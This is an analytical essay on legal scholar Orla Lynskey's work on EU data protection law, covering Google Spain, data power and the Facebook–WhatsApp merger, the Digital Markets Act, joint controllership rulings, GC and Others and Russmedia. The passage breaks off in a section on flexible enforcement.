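# Orla Lynskey on data protection law and the regulation of AI

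## Lynskey's career and the 2015 book on data protection as a separate right

Orla Lynskey is a legal scholar at University College London who writes on data protection law, the European Union's rules on what public and private bodies may do with information about people. The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers much of what AI developers and their customers do, even though its text does not mention artificial intelligence, because developers train AI systems on data about people and customers use the systems to make decisions about people. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, applies alongside the GDPR.

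People disagree about how far the GDPR should restrict AI companies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would, among other changes, let organisations use personal data to develop and operate AI systems without first obtaining consent. Kitson (2026) reports in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Ireland's financial sector oppose the idea. The sample is small, but the respondents apply these rules in their work. The privacy activist Max Schrems objected more sharply in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), saying that everything people have ever typed into a digital system becomes "fair game for AI corporations to use". Whether such a change takes anything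 important away from people depends on what data protection is for, which is the subject of Lynskey's early work.

Lynskey studied law and French at Trinity College Dublin, then law at the College of Europe in Bruges and at Cambridge, where she took her doctorate. She worked in legal practice in Brussels from 2007 to 2009 and taught at the London School of Economics (LSE) from 2012 to 2024, according to the College of Europe's *Orla Lynskey*. Her work in Brussels was in competition law (Vrije Universiteit Brussel profile, *Orla Lynskey*), and that training shows in her later writing on large platforms. She has held the Chair of Law and Technology at University College London since September 2024 (European University Institute profile, *Orla Lynskey*). She is also joint editor-in-chief of *International Data Privacy Law*, an Oxford University Press journal.

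### How the law works

The GDPR covers personal data, which Article 4 defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (the data subject). Names, addresses and fingerprints are easy cases. Albers (2026), in *Conceptualising the Protected Interests in Data Protection Law*, gives harder ones, such as a computer's IP address or a vehicle's identification number. Such a number does not identify anyone on its own, but someone with the right additional records can connect it to a person, and courts have struggled to settle when that possibility is enough to make the number personal data. The information need not be secret or intimate, so a job title on a public web page counts.

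Processing means practically anything one can do with personal data, from collecting them to deleting them. The controller decides why and how the data are processed and carries the main legal duties. It needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, which are the data subject's consent, a contract that makes the processing necessary, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject's interests outweigh them. Processing without consent is therefore not automatically unlawful. Article 9 forbids processing special category data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions, unless an exception applies. Whatever its legal basis, the controller must treat people fairly and openly. It may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected them, a rule known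 as purpose limitation, or keep them longer than that purpose requires.

Data subjects have the right to see the data a controller holds on them, have errors corrected, object to its use, take their data to another service and, in some circumstances, have it erased. Every member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent regulator that handles complaints, investigates and imposes fines. The courts sit above the authorities, with the Court of Justice at the top, and its rulings on data protection bind national courts. Yang and Yan (2026), in *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation*, compare this system to a road system, with driving licences, vehicle checks, no-traffic zones and transport police. The comparison fits because the GDPR mostly permits the use of personal data, subject to conditions.

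The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, legally binding since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, ranks above the statute. Article 7 protects private life, and Article 8 separately gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. Other international human rights documents treat data protection as part of privacy, and it was not obvious what the Charter achieved by making it a separate right.

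### The argument for a separate right

Lynskey compared the two rights directly in *Deconstructing data protection* (2014). Her 2015 book, *The foundations of EU data protection law*, was on the subject of her doctoral research and set the comparison in a wider account of how the law developed.

The EU's first general statute on the subject, the Data Protection Directive of 1995, aimed both to protect people whose data others process and to let personal data move freely between member states. A country with strict rules has a reason to stop data from flowing to a neighbour with none, and a common standard removes that reason. Lynskey's third chapter follows these "dual objectives" from a time when market integration had priority to one when the two aims had equal weight. In this account, data protection began as a regulatory instrument and became a fundamental right. The GDPR still has both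 the market aim and the aim of protecting people.

A separate fundamental right needs its own content, but Lynskey found that up to 2014 the Court of Justice had consistently conflated data protection with privacy. The conflation matters because a judge who treats data protection as a branch of privacy will look for an invasion of privacy before applying the rules at all. Yang and Yan, who cite the 2014 article on this point, describe national courts in Europe that declined to apply data protection provisions where the processing did not plainly infringe privacy. They report that Chinese courts have also dismissed many claims because the data were not private. Separating the rights does not always favour the individual. In the case note *Control over personal data in a digital age*, Lynskey (2015) mentions an English High Court judge who stressed the distinction in 2013 to limit how far people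 could rely on the Charter right in the United Kingdom.

What data protection adds, in Lynskey's view, is more rights over more types of data.

Data protection covers "more types of data" because of how the right to privacy works. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a court first asks whether someone has intruded on a person's private life, and only then whether the intrusion was justified. Using facts that are already public or trivial may not count as an intrusion. Data protection law requires only that the information relate to an identifiable person. It also gives people "more rights", since someone whose privacy nobody has invaded can still demand a copy of their data, have mistakes in it corrected, or move it to a competing provider. Some of these rights have little to do with keeping things private, and Yang and Yan observe that access and portability can even conflict with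 privacy.

Lynskey describes the result as enhanced control over personal data and gives it two purposes. It promotes people's personality rights, roughly their interest in developing and presenting themselves as they choose, and it does so proactively, before any particular harm has occurred. It also reduces what she calls power and information asymmetries. An insurer or a platform may know a great deal about its customers, who know very little about what it holds or what it concludes from it. A right to be left alone is not much use against that imbalance where the customers handed the data over themselves. (Lynskey later turned this strand into an account of "data power", the power a company draws from controlling data flows.)

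The article concluded that judges should recognise the distinction explicitly. The book also called for explicit recognition of the control dimension, but warned that individual control has practical and conceptual limits. A judgment issued shortly before the book tested most of these ideas.

### Google Spain

In 1998, a regional newspaper in Spain reported Mario Costeja González's insolvency proceedings over social security debts. It later put the report online, where a Google search for his name would find it. He asked the newspaper to delete the piece, since the matter was long closed, but it refused because the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs had ordered the publication. He also asked Google to remove the links. The Spanish data protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper and upheld the one against Google. Google sued to annul that decision, and the Spanish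 court referred questions to the Court of Justice, which answered them in May 2014 under the 1995 Directive.

Google's defence was largely that it did not know which of the data it handled were personal, and that an operator processes personal data only if it knows this. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, partly agreed. He said Google's files contained personal data in a "haphazard, indiscriminate and random manner", and that a company should be a controller only if it knows it is handling personal data and intends to process them as such. The Court disagreed, because the Directive's definition of a controller does not mention knowledge or intention, and excluding search engines from it would leave a large gap in the protection. Google was therefore a controller. The same reasoning would seem to apply to anyone who copies web pages in bulk to train a language model,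 though Lynskey's note does not discuss that. Google also ran the search engine from the United States, while its Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. This did not help its case, because the advertising paid for the search engine and the Court considered that a close enough link between the two.

The Court held that a search engine must remove links from the results of a search for a person's name if its processing of them does not comply with the Directive, even if the linked pages remain lawfully online. Costeja González did not have to prove that the links harmed him. It was enough that the processing had become irrelevant, excessive or out of date, or that his interests outweighed the interests on the other side. As a rule, the data subject's rights override both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information, though they may not if, for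 instance, the person is a public figure. The report on Costeja González was sixteen years old and sensitive, and the Court saw no overriding public interest in it. Google fared worse than the newspaper because it did not appear to qualify for the journalism exemption, and because a search by name gathers scattered pages into a profile, which can intrude more than any one page does. The Court limited Google's duty to its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", a phrase that mattered a good deal in later cases.

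The judgment met heavy criticism. In her case note, Lynskey defended it as "normatively coherent", meaning that its parts serve one purpose. Effective control needs both the wide definition of a controller and the right to have data deleted. If ignorance had excused Google, Costeja González would have had nobody to exercise his right against, and if the Court had sent him back to the newspaper first, he would have lost, because the newspaper was entitled to publish. The facts also illustrate the claim that data protection covers more types of data than privacy does. A newspaper had printed this information on a ministry's orders, so it was hardly private in the ordinary sense, but he could still have the links removed. Lynskey read the judgment as implicit support for control over personal data whether or not the data are private. The support was only implicit because the Court still referred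 to the two rights in the singular.

Lynskey objected to the name that the press and politicians gave the ruling, the "right to be forgotten". Harm to the person is neither necessary nor sufficient for removal. Removal depends on whether the processing breaks the rules, and a mere wish to be forgotten is not enough. The Court and its Advocate General in fact agreed on this. Lynskey thought that the label had led people to exaggerate the judgment's consequences, and she pointed out that a House of Lords committee had misread the Commission's submissions in this way.

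The note also criticises the ruling. Lynskey called it "remarkable" that the Court never referred directly to the right to freedom of expression. The Court had reasoned that search engines intrude more than single pages do because they spread information widely and easily. By the same reasoning, removing a link takes more from the public than removing a page would. Lynskey was also uneasy that the ruling left Google to decide what is in the public interest, a task that usually falls to public authorities. Google promptly set up an advisory council and toured Europe with it, framing the debate as one person's right to be forgotten against everybody's right to information. Lynskey objected that data protection also serves society, since people who feel watched behave differently.

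Lynskey's largest doubt is whether individuals can control their personal data. She writes that it may be too late for such control, and that in an age of Big Data it is "arguably naïve" to believe that individuals can exercise it effectively. Purpose limitation requires a company to specify in advance what it wants the data for, while Big Data depends on gathering huge volumes and then looking for correlations. She cites the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, who considers the idea that data protection law can deliver individual control one of several fallacies on which that law rests, and she allows that he may be right that the law must look in other directions. This concession is awkward for her argument because control is what the separate right was supposed to add.

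### Reviewers, a rival account and later work

Herke Kranenborg, reviewing *The Foundations of EU Data Protection Law* for *International Data Privacy Law*, found the analysis impressively accessible and praised Lynskey for tackling difficult questions that other scholars raise but leave unresolved. Booksellers use the passage as publicity, so it is weak evidence of the book's quality. Ferretti (2016) reviewed the book in the *European Data Protection Law Review*, and the *Common Market Law Review*, a leading journal of general EU law, also published a review. Meanwhile, EU legislation was also moving towards treating data protection as distinct from privacy. The GDPR's opening article refers to data protection where the 1995 Directive referred to privacy, and the term "privacy by design" became "data protection by design". Yang and Yan attribute this change to the Lisbon Treaty and to the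 long-standing difficulty of justifying such broad rules by privacy alone.

Scholars who accept that the rights are distinct still disagree about what gives data protection its content. Tzanou (2013), in *Data protection as a fundamental right next to privacy?*, written before Lynskey's book, set two conditions for a fully-fledged right. Courts should recognise a core or essence of it, and they should judge infringements solely by data protection principles, without recourse to privacy. By that standard, Lynskey's account is open to the objection that control and a fairer balance of power explain why the right is worth having, but judges cannot use them to decide when somebody has breached it, as they can with a principle such as purpose limitation.

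Lynskey's work offers material for a reply. Principles need interpreting, and in *Google Spain* no principle settled whether a company that indexes pages indiscriminately is a controller. The Court decided the question partly by asking what the protection was meant to achieve. Legislatures can also rewrite the principles, and if the right consists of nothing else, nobody can say when a rewriting has gone too far. Tzanou's essence is meant to prevent that, but it is hard to see how anyone could decide what belongs to the essence without some view of the right's purpose. Lynskey's position seems stronger on this point, provided that the law can serve the purpose she names.

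Recent writers question that proviso. Albers agrees that data protection is distinct, but sees it as a bundle of guarantees to which all the fundamental rights contribute, and calls the separate right in documents like the Charter "fruitful, although not indispensable". Yang and Yan repeatedly cite Lynskey on the difference between privacy and data protection, but move away from individual control. They want the law to regulate data as it regulates other infrastructure, through well-funded regulators and duties on institutions. They argue that a person with only a veto over their own data cannot address harms to whole groups, which AI makes worse. They admit that the regulators are a weak point because some national authorities are overloaded and short of money.

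Both sides can claim the German Constitutional Court's 1983 ruling on a planned population census, which declared a right to "informational self-determination". Lynskey's case note cites the decision for the idea that individuals must in principle be able to determine who gets their data and for what use. Yang and Yan emphasize that the court demanded safeguards such as independent oversight and limits on purpose, parliament passed a revised law, and the census went ahead in 1987 without any citizen gaining a veto over it. If they are right that the protection came from these safeguards, reducing power imbalances is the stronger of Lynskey's two purposes, since regulators can pursue it even where individuals control very little. That purpose also led her back to competition law.

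## Data power and Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp

In 2014 Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion. WhatsApp sold no advertising and earned little, but it had 600 million users, and Facebook could learn a lot from data about them. Lynskey discusses the purchase in at least three papers because she thinks the authorities that approved it considered only one kind of power.

### What data power is

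Lynskey (2019), in *Grappling with "data power"*, defines data power as the many-sided power a company gains from controlling data flows. A platform stands between its users, advertisers and sellers, and can gather data about all of them. Every platform can do this to some extent, but Lynskey singles out Google and Facebook for the volume and variety of the data they collect. In 2016 they owned eight of the ten most used smartphone apps in the United States. They are also chokepoints, since an app that Google shuts out of its Android system will probably fail.

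Data power is chiefly the power to profile people and influence what they think. A platform that profiles its users can estimate the lowest quality each will accept and show some of them poorer products first. As an example of influence, Lynskey cites research in which Google searches for typically African-American names returned less neutral results than searches for Caucasian names. Users who trust a search engine to be neutral are unlikely to notice this difference.

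Lynskey distinguishes data power from three other kinds of power. Policy power is influence over public debate and legislation, which companies gain by lobbying and funding research. Media power is control over what people see, which platforms have without the legal duties of the press. It is hard to separate from data power, because influence over opinion is a large part of data power too. Market power is a company's ability to act largely independently of its competitors and customers, and competition law mostly depends on finding that a company has it.

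An authority has to define a market before it can find market power. It asks whether customers would switch to another supplier after a small but significant price rise, and counts the suppliers they would switch to as part of the same market. This test makes little sense for a free service, because a five per cent increase on a price of zero is still zero. Lynskey adds that the results may not match what users experience. Platforms may compete for the same advertisers, but somebody who wants a second-hand bicycle is more likely to try eBay than Facebook. The example is dated, since Facebook now has its own Marketplace, but the problem with free services remains.

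### The review of the merger

The European Commission had no automatic right to review the WhatsApp deal because WhatsApp's turnover was too low. According to Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*, Facebook asked the Commission to review it to avoid separate reviews in three member states. The Commission cleared the purchase in October 2014 after a routine first-stage review. It reasoned in *Commission approves acquisition of WhatsApp by Facebook* (2014) that WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger were not close competitors, that many people used both, and that switching to another app was easy. It also found that even if Facebook used WhatsApp data to target advertisements, plenty of valuable user data would remain outside Facebook's exclusive control. The Commission considered the concentration of data only so far as it might harm competition in advertising, and said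 that privacy concerns fell outside competition law.

Facebook had told the Commission twice that it could not reliably match WhatsApp and Facebook accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission found that this had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it. In May 2017 it fined the company €110 million, well under one per cent of WhatsApp's purchase price.

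The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) explains that the clearance stood and that the 2014 review had included an "even if" assessment, which assumed that Facebook and WhatsApp accounts could be matched. This counts against one of Lynskey's explanations for why the Commission ignored the effect on users, that it naively thought the data would be hard to combine. But it supports her main complaint, because if truthful answers would have led to the same decision, the problem was what the Commission was willing to consider.

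In Lynskey's view, the main thing the Commission left out was how combining the data would affect the people it described. The legal scholar Inge Graef pointed out the same omission on an LSE blog before the Commission published its full decision.

In *Non-price Effects of Mergers* (2018), a note for the OECD, Lynskey also finds a fault in the competition analysis itself. Lynskey points out that a very high percentage of WhatsApp's users were already on Facebook and could easily have used Messenger. The Commission took the two apps' different privacy policies as one sign that they were not close competitors. Following the antitrust scholars Maurice Stucke and Allen Grunes, Lynskey thinks the difference could equally mean that the apps competed on privacy. In that case WhatsApp was a "maverick" whose purchase took a more private option off the market. This is plausible, though users may also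 have preferred WhatsApp because it needed only a phone number.

Authorities tend to assume that data protection law already makes markets reflect what people want, so if companies do not compete on privacy, customers presumably do not care about it. Lynskey suggests that powerful companies may instead have already pushed privacy standards down, or that the market may be failing in a way the law has not corrected. Each merger that authorities approve then leaves fewer companies that might compete on privacy.

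Lynskey (2018), in *A legal response to data-driven mergers*, adds that competition law and data protection law are in tension. The availability of so much personal data elsewhere reassured the Commission. Under data protection law that abundance is a problem, because trade in personal data is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation or the rule that companies should collect no more than they need. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission let the purchase proceed provided WhatsApp honoured its existing promises to users. In practice, Lynskey says, users got a notice that their names and phone numbers would go to Facebook, and could take it or leave it.

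Competition authorities can take some account of privacy without changing their aims. Francisco Costa-Cabral and Lynskey argued in "Family ties" (2017) that data protection law can serve as a benchmark when an authority assesses competition on quality. The Commission did something similar in 2016, when Microsoft bought LinkedIn. It reasoned that if Microsoft squeezed out XING, a rival professional network, users would have less choice over privacy, and it obtained commitments from Microsoft. Critics reply that if competition law takes in privacy, it will end up taking in every other public goal and become "a law of everything". Lynskey accepts that competition law cannot be used to achieve data protection's aims. She also admits that nobody knows how to weigh a lower price against worse privacy, and that gaining more data about customers does not always make a company's service worse.

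A company can also gain data power by contract. Lynskey's example is the agreement between DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and the Royal Free, a National Health Service trust in London. The trust gave DeepMind the data of 1.6 million patients without their consent and, on her account, without a commitment from DeepMind to keep the data separate from Alphabet's. Consent is only one possible legal basis, and the missing commitment matters more to her argument because it left open whether Alphabet, which already held a great deal of data about people, could add their medical records. Merger control did not apply because no merger took place. Critics of tougher merger review object that companies barred from merging could simply agree to share data.

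### A special responsibility

Data protection law seems an unlikely source of extra duties for powerful companies because it appears to apply regardless of size. It exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes, but the Court of Justice has declined to use that exemption to spare people who process very little data. Sweden prosecuted Bodil Lindqvist, who was taking a part-time word-processing course, for putting details of her church colleagues on a website without asking them. The Court denied her the exemption because an indefinite number of people could read the page. František Ryneš put up a camera outside his front door after attacks on his family. He could not watch the footage live and deleted it weekly, but the Court denied him the exemption too because the camera recorded part of a public footpath.

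Lynskey replies that small size exempts no one from the law, but that scale matters once the law applies. In *Google Spain*, the Court considered both Google's ubiquity and the profiles its searches produce when judging how serious the interference was. Scale also affects how much a controller must do. The Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR would have exempted small and medium-sized companies from some duties. Critics objected that the few programmers behind a fitness app might hold sensitive data on huge numbers of people, while a textile manufacturer with thousands of workers might hold very little. Parliament instead suggested requiring a data protection officer at any company that processed data on more than 5,000 people in a year. The final text requires an officer in several cases, including when a company's core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring "on a large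 scale". More generally, the GDPR requires more of controllers whose processing creates more risk.

Lynskey infers from this a basis for giving companies with data power a "special responsibility". The phrase comes from competition law, where a dominant company must take care not to damage the competition that remains, and may have to avoid conduct that would be lawful for a smaller competitor. A company with data power would likewise owe people more than other controllers do. Lynskey also draws on human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights holds that states must protect private life from interference by private parties as well as by the state, and she sees good reason to restrain companies whose power rivals a state's.

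The inference has a gap, because scale in her examples affects how the law treats a particular use of data, while a special responsibility would apply to a company as such. Someone could accept all of the examples and conclude that the GDPR already adjusts its duties well enough. But Lynskey claims only a "normative nudge", meaning a reason for legislators to act, and her argument supports that claim fairly well. The EU's refusal to exempt small companies does not undermine it, because the critics objected to using a company's size as a measure of risk, while she looks at the volume and variety of data and at a company's reach.

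### Three responses

Lynskey doubts that strengthening data protection law would be a sufficient response, because the law relies heavily on individuals and because authorities had done little to enforce it. The GDPR brought higher fines and allows organisations to complain on people's behalf, but most member states chose not to let them do so without a mandate from the person concerned.

A more drastic response is to treat the companies as public utilities or break them up. In 2014 the European Parliament called for proposals to separate search engines from other commercial services, without result. A milder version would make companies share their data with competitors, as the owner of an essential facility must sometimes share access to it. Lynskey objects that this way of reducing market power would worsen people's privacy, because it would copy their data to companies they had never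 dealt with. Her objection seems decisive against sharing personal data in bulk.

She prefers a separate review of data-driven mergers on non-economic grounds. EU merger law already lets member states oppose a merger to protect interests such as media plurality, even if the merger does not harm competition. She argues that data protection deserves the same treatment because the Charter protects both media pluralism and personal data. A separate review could also consider a company's purchases together. Google had bought more than one company a week on average since 2010, including DeepMind. Competition authorities judge each deal alone, and many purchases of start-ups with low turnover never reach them.

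Lynskey admits that nobody has said how much data is too much, but she answers that the Commission supports a monitor that measures risks to media pluralism, even though pluralism is no easier to quantify. Large datasets are also useful, for example in making search results more relevant. Timing is another difficulty, because a regulator that acts early knows too little about a technology, and one that waits may find it too entrenched to change.

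Some economists deny that data give companies a lasting advantage. David Evans and Richard Schmalensee called it "naïve armchair economics" to suppose that a company cannot compete without personal data. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said that what matters is what a company does with its data rather than how much it has. Lynskey acknowledges that researchers have not settled this question, or how far network effects (a service becoming more valuable as more people use it) entrench the largest platforms. She replies that Google and Facebook guard their data closely, keep buying more, and do not let users pay with money instead.

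That reply shows that the companies value data, but not that their rivals need the same data. She could give the better reply that Varian, Evans and Schmalensee are talking about competition between companies, and a company can profile its users and exploit what it learns whether or not a rival could do the same.

### Rulings and laws since 2019

The point about paying with money is out of date, because Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, introduced a choice between paying and consenting in November 2023, a few months after losing a case in the Court of Justice. The case arose from a 2019 decision by Germany's competition authority that Facebook was abusing its dominance in the way it combined users' data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) ruled that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR when it investigates an abuse of dominance, but must take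 account of any decision or investigation by the data protection authority.

The Court also held that users can validly consent to a dominant company's use of their data. But dominance can create a "clear imbalance" (quoted in VideoWeek), so it is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely. This comes close to Lynskey's argument, since the same consent form may be valid for a small company and invalid for Facebook. Kuenzler (2025), in *Meta's peculiar acumen*, stresses that the company also gained from the ruling, because it may charge an appropriate fee for a version offered to users who refuse to let it process their data.

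The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on the largest platforms, goes further. It applies only to "gatekeepers", which the Commission designates mainly by turnover, market value and number of users, so legislators did not have to decide how much data is too much. Article 5(2) requires a gatekeeper to give users a specific choice and obtain valid consent before it combines their data across its main services, as AZOP's *DMA and GDPR* notes. Meta therefore needs users' consent to combine WhatsApp and Facebook data, which the Commission declined to treat as a concern in 2014. The rule still relies on individual consent, which Lynskey distrusts. Gatekeepers must also tell the Commission about planned purchases of digital companies, but the Act does not let the Commission block a purchase on privacy grounds.

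Enforcement has been slow. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because its pay-or-consent model did not offer a service that used less personal data, as Munch (2025) reports in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*. Meta had by then added a "less personalised ads" option, but BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, complains that it appeared late in the process and in language that steered people away from it. Meta then committed to offering a new choice from January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025). In June 2026 the EU's General Court upheld Messenger's gatekeeper designation (dpa-AFX, *EU-Einstufung von Metas Messenger rechtens*, 2026). It annulled Marketplace's designation, but the annulment made little practical difference because the Commission had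 already withdrawn that designation (Euronews, *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission*, 2026).

Meta has also used its control of WhatsApp to restrict rival AI assistants, first banning them and later letting them back for a fee. The Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier terms for up to three years while it investigates, because the exclusion risked irreparable harm to the market for AI assistants (MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). In 2014, the Commission had described messaging as a market where positions change often. But the order protects competitors and does not address what Meta learns about its users.

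Lynskey's influence on some of the policy debate is documented. LSE's *Pursuing effective data protection* reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, cited her research in a 2016 opinion on big data. It also reports that a House of Lords committee used her evidence to support its recommendation that the government consider a public-interest test for data-driven mergers. LSE wrote this account for a national assessment of research, so it had an interest in finding influence, but readers can check the citations. The account adds that the Commission referred to data protection once in its WhatsApp decision and 26 times in its LinkedIn decision, which shows a change but not who caused it. The account predates the 2023 ruling and the DMA, which are connected with Lynskey's work only in that they resemble it.

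## Facebook pages, Google Search and the limits of a law that applies to everyone

If companies with data power should owe people more than other controllers do, perhaps a sports club or a neighbour should owe them less. Lynskey (2023) considers this question in *Complete and effective data protection*. The title comes from the Court of Justice, which since *Google Spain* has cited the need for "effective and complete" protection to justify reading the law broadly. Lynskey takes "complete" to mean that the law applies broadly and "effective" to mean that it works in practice. She argues that the Court's pursuit of complete protection has put effective protection at risk.

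### The law of everything

The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova called data protection "the law of everything" in 2018. Her example is Stratumseind, a nightlife street in Eindhoven where a public-private project gathered data on rainfall, wind and much else to predict and calm antisocial behaviour. Purtova reasons that even the weather data could be personal data, because the project used it to assess and influence people on the street and its sensors could help to identify them. The Court has also interpreted "personal data" broadly. In *Nowak* (2017) it held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are both the candidate's personal data, because information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect.

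Lynskey accepts this breadth because the law exists to protect people's rights, and a person needs protection once somebody uses rainfall figures to judge whether they are likely to commit a crime. Such data also need not be personal all the time. Data about how a car performs, for instance, become personal only when someone uses them to evaluate the driver.

Lynskey questions applying the law on similar terms to everyone, from multinationals to corner shops and private individuals like Bodil Lindqvist. Advocate General Michal Bobek gave the example of someone in a pub who shares with a few friends an email containing an unflattering remark about a neighbour. That person becomes a controller, and Bobek noted that the Commission had difficulty explaining at the hearing where the law stops applying. Yet many of a controller's duties, such as keeping records that prove compliance, presuppose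 an organisation with staff and procedures.

"Everything" and "everyone" are harder to separate than this suggests, because whenever the definition of personal data widens, more people become controllers. Lynskey can accept that, since she mainly wants to vary what different controllers must do.

### Responsible for data they cannot see

Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices, whether or not they had Facebook accounts, and compiled statistics about them for the company. In 2018 the Court held that the company and Facebook were joint controllers, because the company had given Facebook the opportunity to place the cookies and had set the parameters for the statistics.

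A year later the Court showed that the parameters were not essential. Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook when the page loaded, even if nobody clicked it, and the shop had no influence over what Facebook then did with the data. The Court divided the processing into stages and made the shop a joint controller only for collecting and transmitting the data. Neither the shop nor the company in the earlier case needed access to the data to be responsible for them.

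Lynskey applies these rulings to a student society with a Facebook page. As a joint controller, the society has to respond when people ask to see, correct or delete their data, but it doesn't hold any of that data. The GDPR requires joint controllers to agree who does what, which is hardly realistic between a few students and Meta. The society can comply only because Meta chose to add a contract term under which Meta handles such requests itself. It is also hard for the society to tell visitors what happens to their data. Lynskey illustrates this with a specimen website notice, borrowed from two other scholars, that includes the sentence "We do not know what Facebook does with the data."

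Meta's contract term weakens the example a little, because a visitor can still get Meta to delete their data. But it also supports Lynskey's suspicion that the visitor gains very little from having the society as a second controller.

The Court's approach has benefits. The privacy organisation noyb, which Max Schrems founded, filed 101 complaints against websites that used Google Analytics or Facebook's business tools, alleging that they sent data to the United States illegally. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, replied that each website operator must check carefully whether it can use such a tool lawfully. An operator who might face a penalty has a reason to press Google for changes. Lynskey accepts this, but points out that the real power over the data lies with the companies that supply the tools, not with the millions who embed them.

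She prefers the reasoning in a case about Jehovah's Witnesses, which extended joint control to the body in charge. Preaching members took notes about the people they visited and decided for themselves what to write down, but the Court held the religious community jointly responsible because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. The Belgian data protection authority used the same logic against IAB Europe, a standards body for online advertising whose framework specifies how its members record and pass on users' consent. This let the authority examine nearly the whole industry through one organisation.

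In 2023 Lynskey thought it "highly likely" that such a body would count as a controller. IAB Europe had appealed, and the Belgian court had referred the case to the Court of Justice (CJEU). The questions listed in the CJEU's *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024) included whether a body without access to the data can be a joint controller, and whether it is also responsible for what third parties later do with them. As Lynskey had predicted, the Court ruled that IAB Europe must count as a joint controller, subject to checks by the Belgian courts, according to SCL's *CJEU issues ruling in IAB Europe referral about auctioning of personal data*. The Court also limited the joint liability of such a body, which does not extend automatically to later processing, according to DataGuidance's *CJEU clarifies role of IAB Europe in TCF compliance*. The limit is sensible, but it makes action against a standards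 body alone less useful, since an authority that objects to what advertisers do afterwards may still have to pursue the advertisers.

### How a ban became a right to complain

Google Search handles special category data because many web pages reveal someone's health, religion or politics. None of the exceptions to the ban in Article 9 readily fits a search engine. For example, Google cannot get explicit consent from everyone whom a web page mentions. Read literally, the ban would make Google Search illegal.

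The Court avoided that result in *GC and Others* (2019). It held that the ban applies to search engines as it does to every other controller. It then reasoned that a search engine is responsible only for linking to pages that others have published, so the ban can apply to it only through a check made at the request of the person concerned. The Court based this on the phrase "responsibilities, powers and capabilities" from *Google Spain*, which Lynskey calls the responsibilities formula.

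In Lynskey's view, the Court thus turned a prohibition into a right. A prohibition would require Google to justify a link to sensitive information before showing it, whereas under a right the link stays up until the person concerned discovers it and objects. By August 2023 people had sent Google 1.4 million requests to remove links, but Lynskey notes that we cannot tell from this figure who makes the requests or whether Google handles them properly.

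She also objects that the GDPR does not contain the formula or any guidance on it, so nobody can predict which other controllers may rely on it. She worries too that it could reward bad design, because a company whose product design makes compliance impossible might end up with lighter duties than a careful competitor. She extends this worry to tools like ChatGPT.

Other scholars call the ruling a "safety valve", and Lynskey accepts that search engines might be useful enough to justify an accommodation. It is hard to see what better ruling the Court could have made, since the literal reading would have shut down web search and exempting search engines would have left people with no protection against them. She suggests that proportionality, which requires an interference with a right to go no further than its aim demands, might give a more rigorous test, but she admits that a flat ban is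 hard to interpret proportionately. Her argument is therefore strongest as a case for legislators to settle the matter.

In December 2025 the CJEU applied the same ban much more strictly in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). The case concerned Russmedia, which owns a Romanian website for classified advertisements. In 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement there that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The first court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court then found for Russmedia, reasoning that it merely hosted what its users wrote.

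The Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a controller. Before publication, a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person described in them. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take measures against the copying of such advertisements, and it cannot rely on the EU rules that shield hosting services from liability.

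Russmedia has to apply the ban in advance, while Google applies it on request. The two rulings are compatible because an advertisement reaches the public only when the marketplace publishes it, whereas a search engine links to pages that are already online. *GC* therefore still governs search engines, but *Russmedia* shows that a company cannot count on similar treatment just because it would be difficult to check everything in advance. Woods (2025) notes that some commentators question how far the ruling extends to other situations.

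*Russmedia* does not ease Lynskey's more general concern. Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision* raises doubts about whether small companies and sites with very many advertisements can carry out such checks. If they cannot, the Court has again made protection more complete without making it more effective.

### Why flexible enforcement is no easy cure

Regulators could leave the rules broad and enforce them in stages, first persuading, then warning, and penalising only those who still do not comply. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made this "enforcement pyramid" influential in other fields. It would spare the student society an immediate penalty and give regulators more time for Meta.

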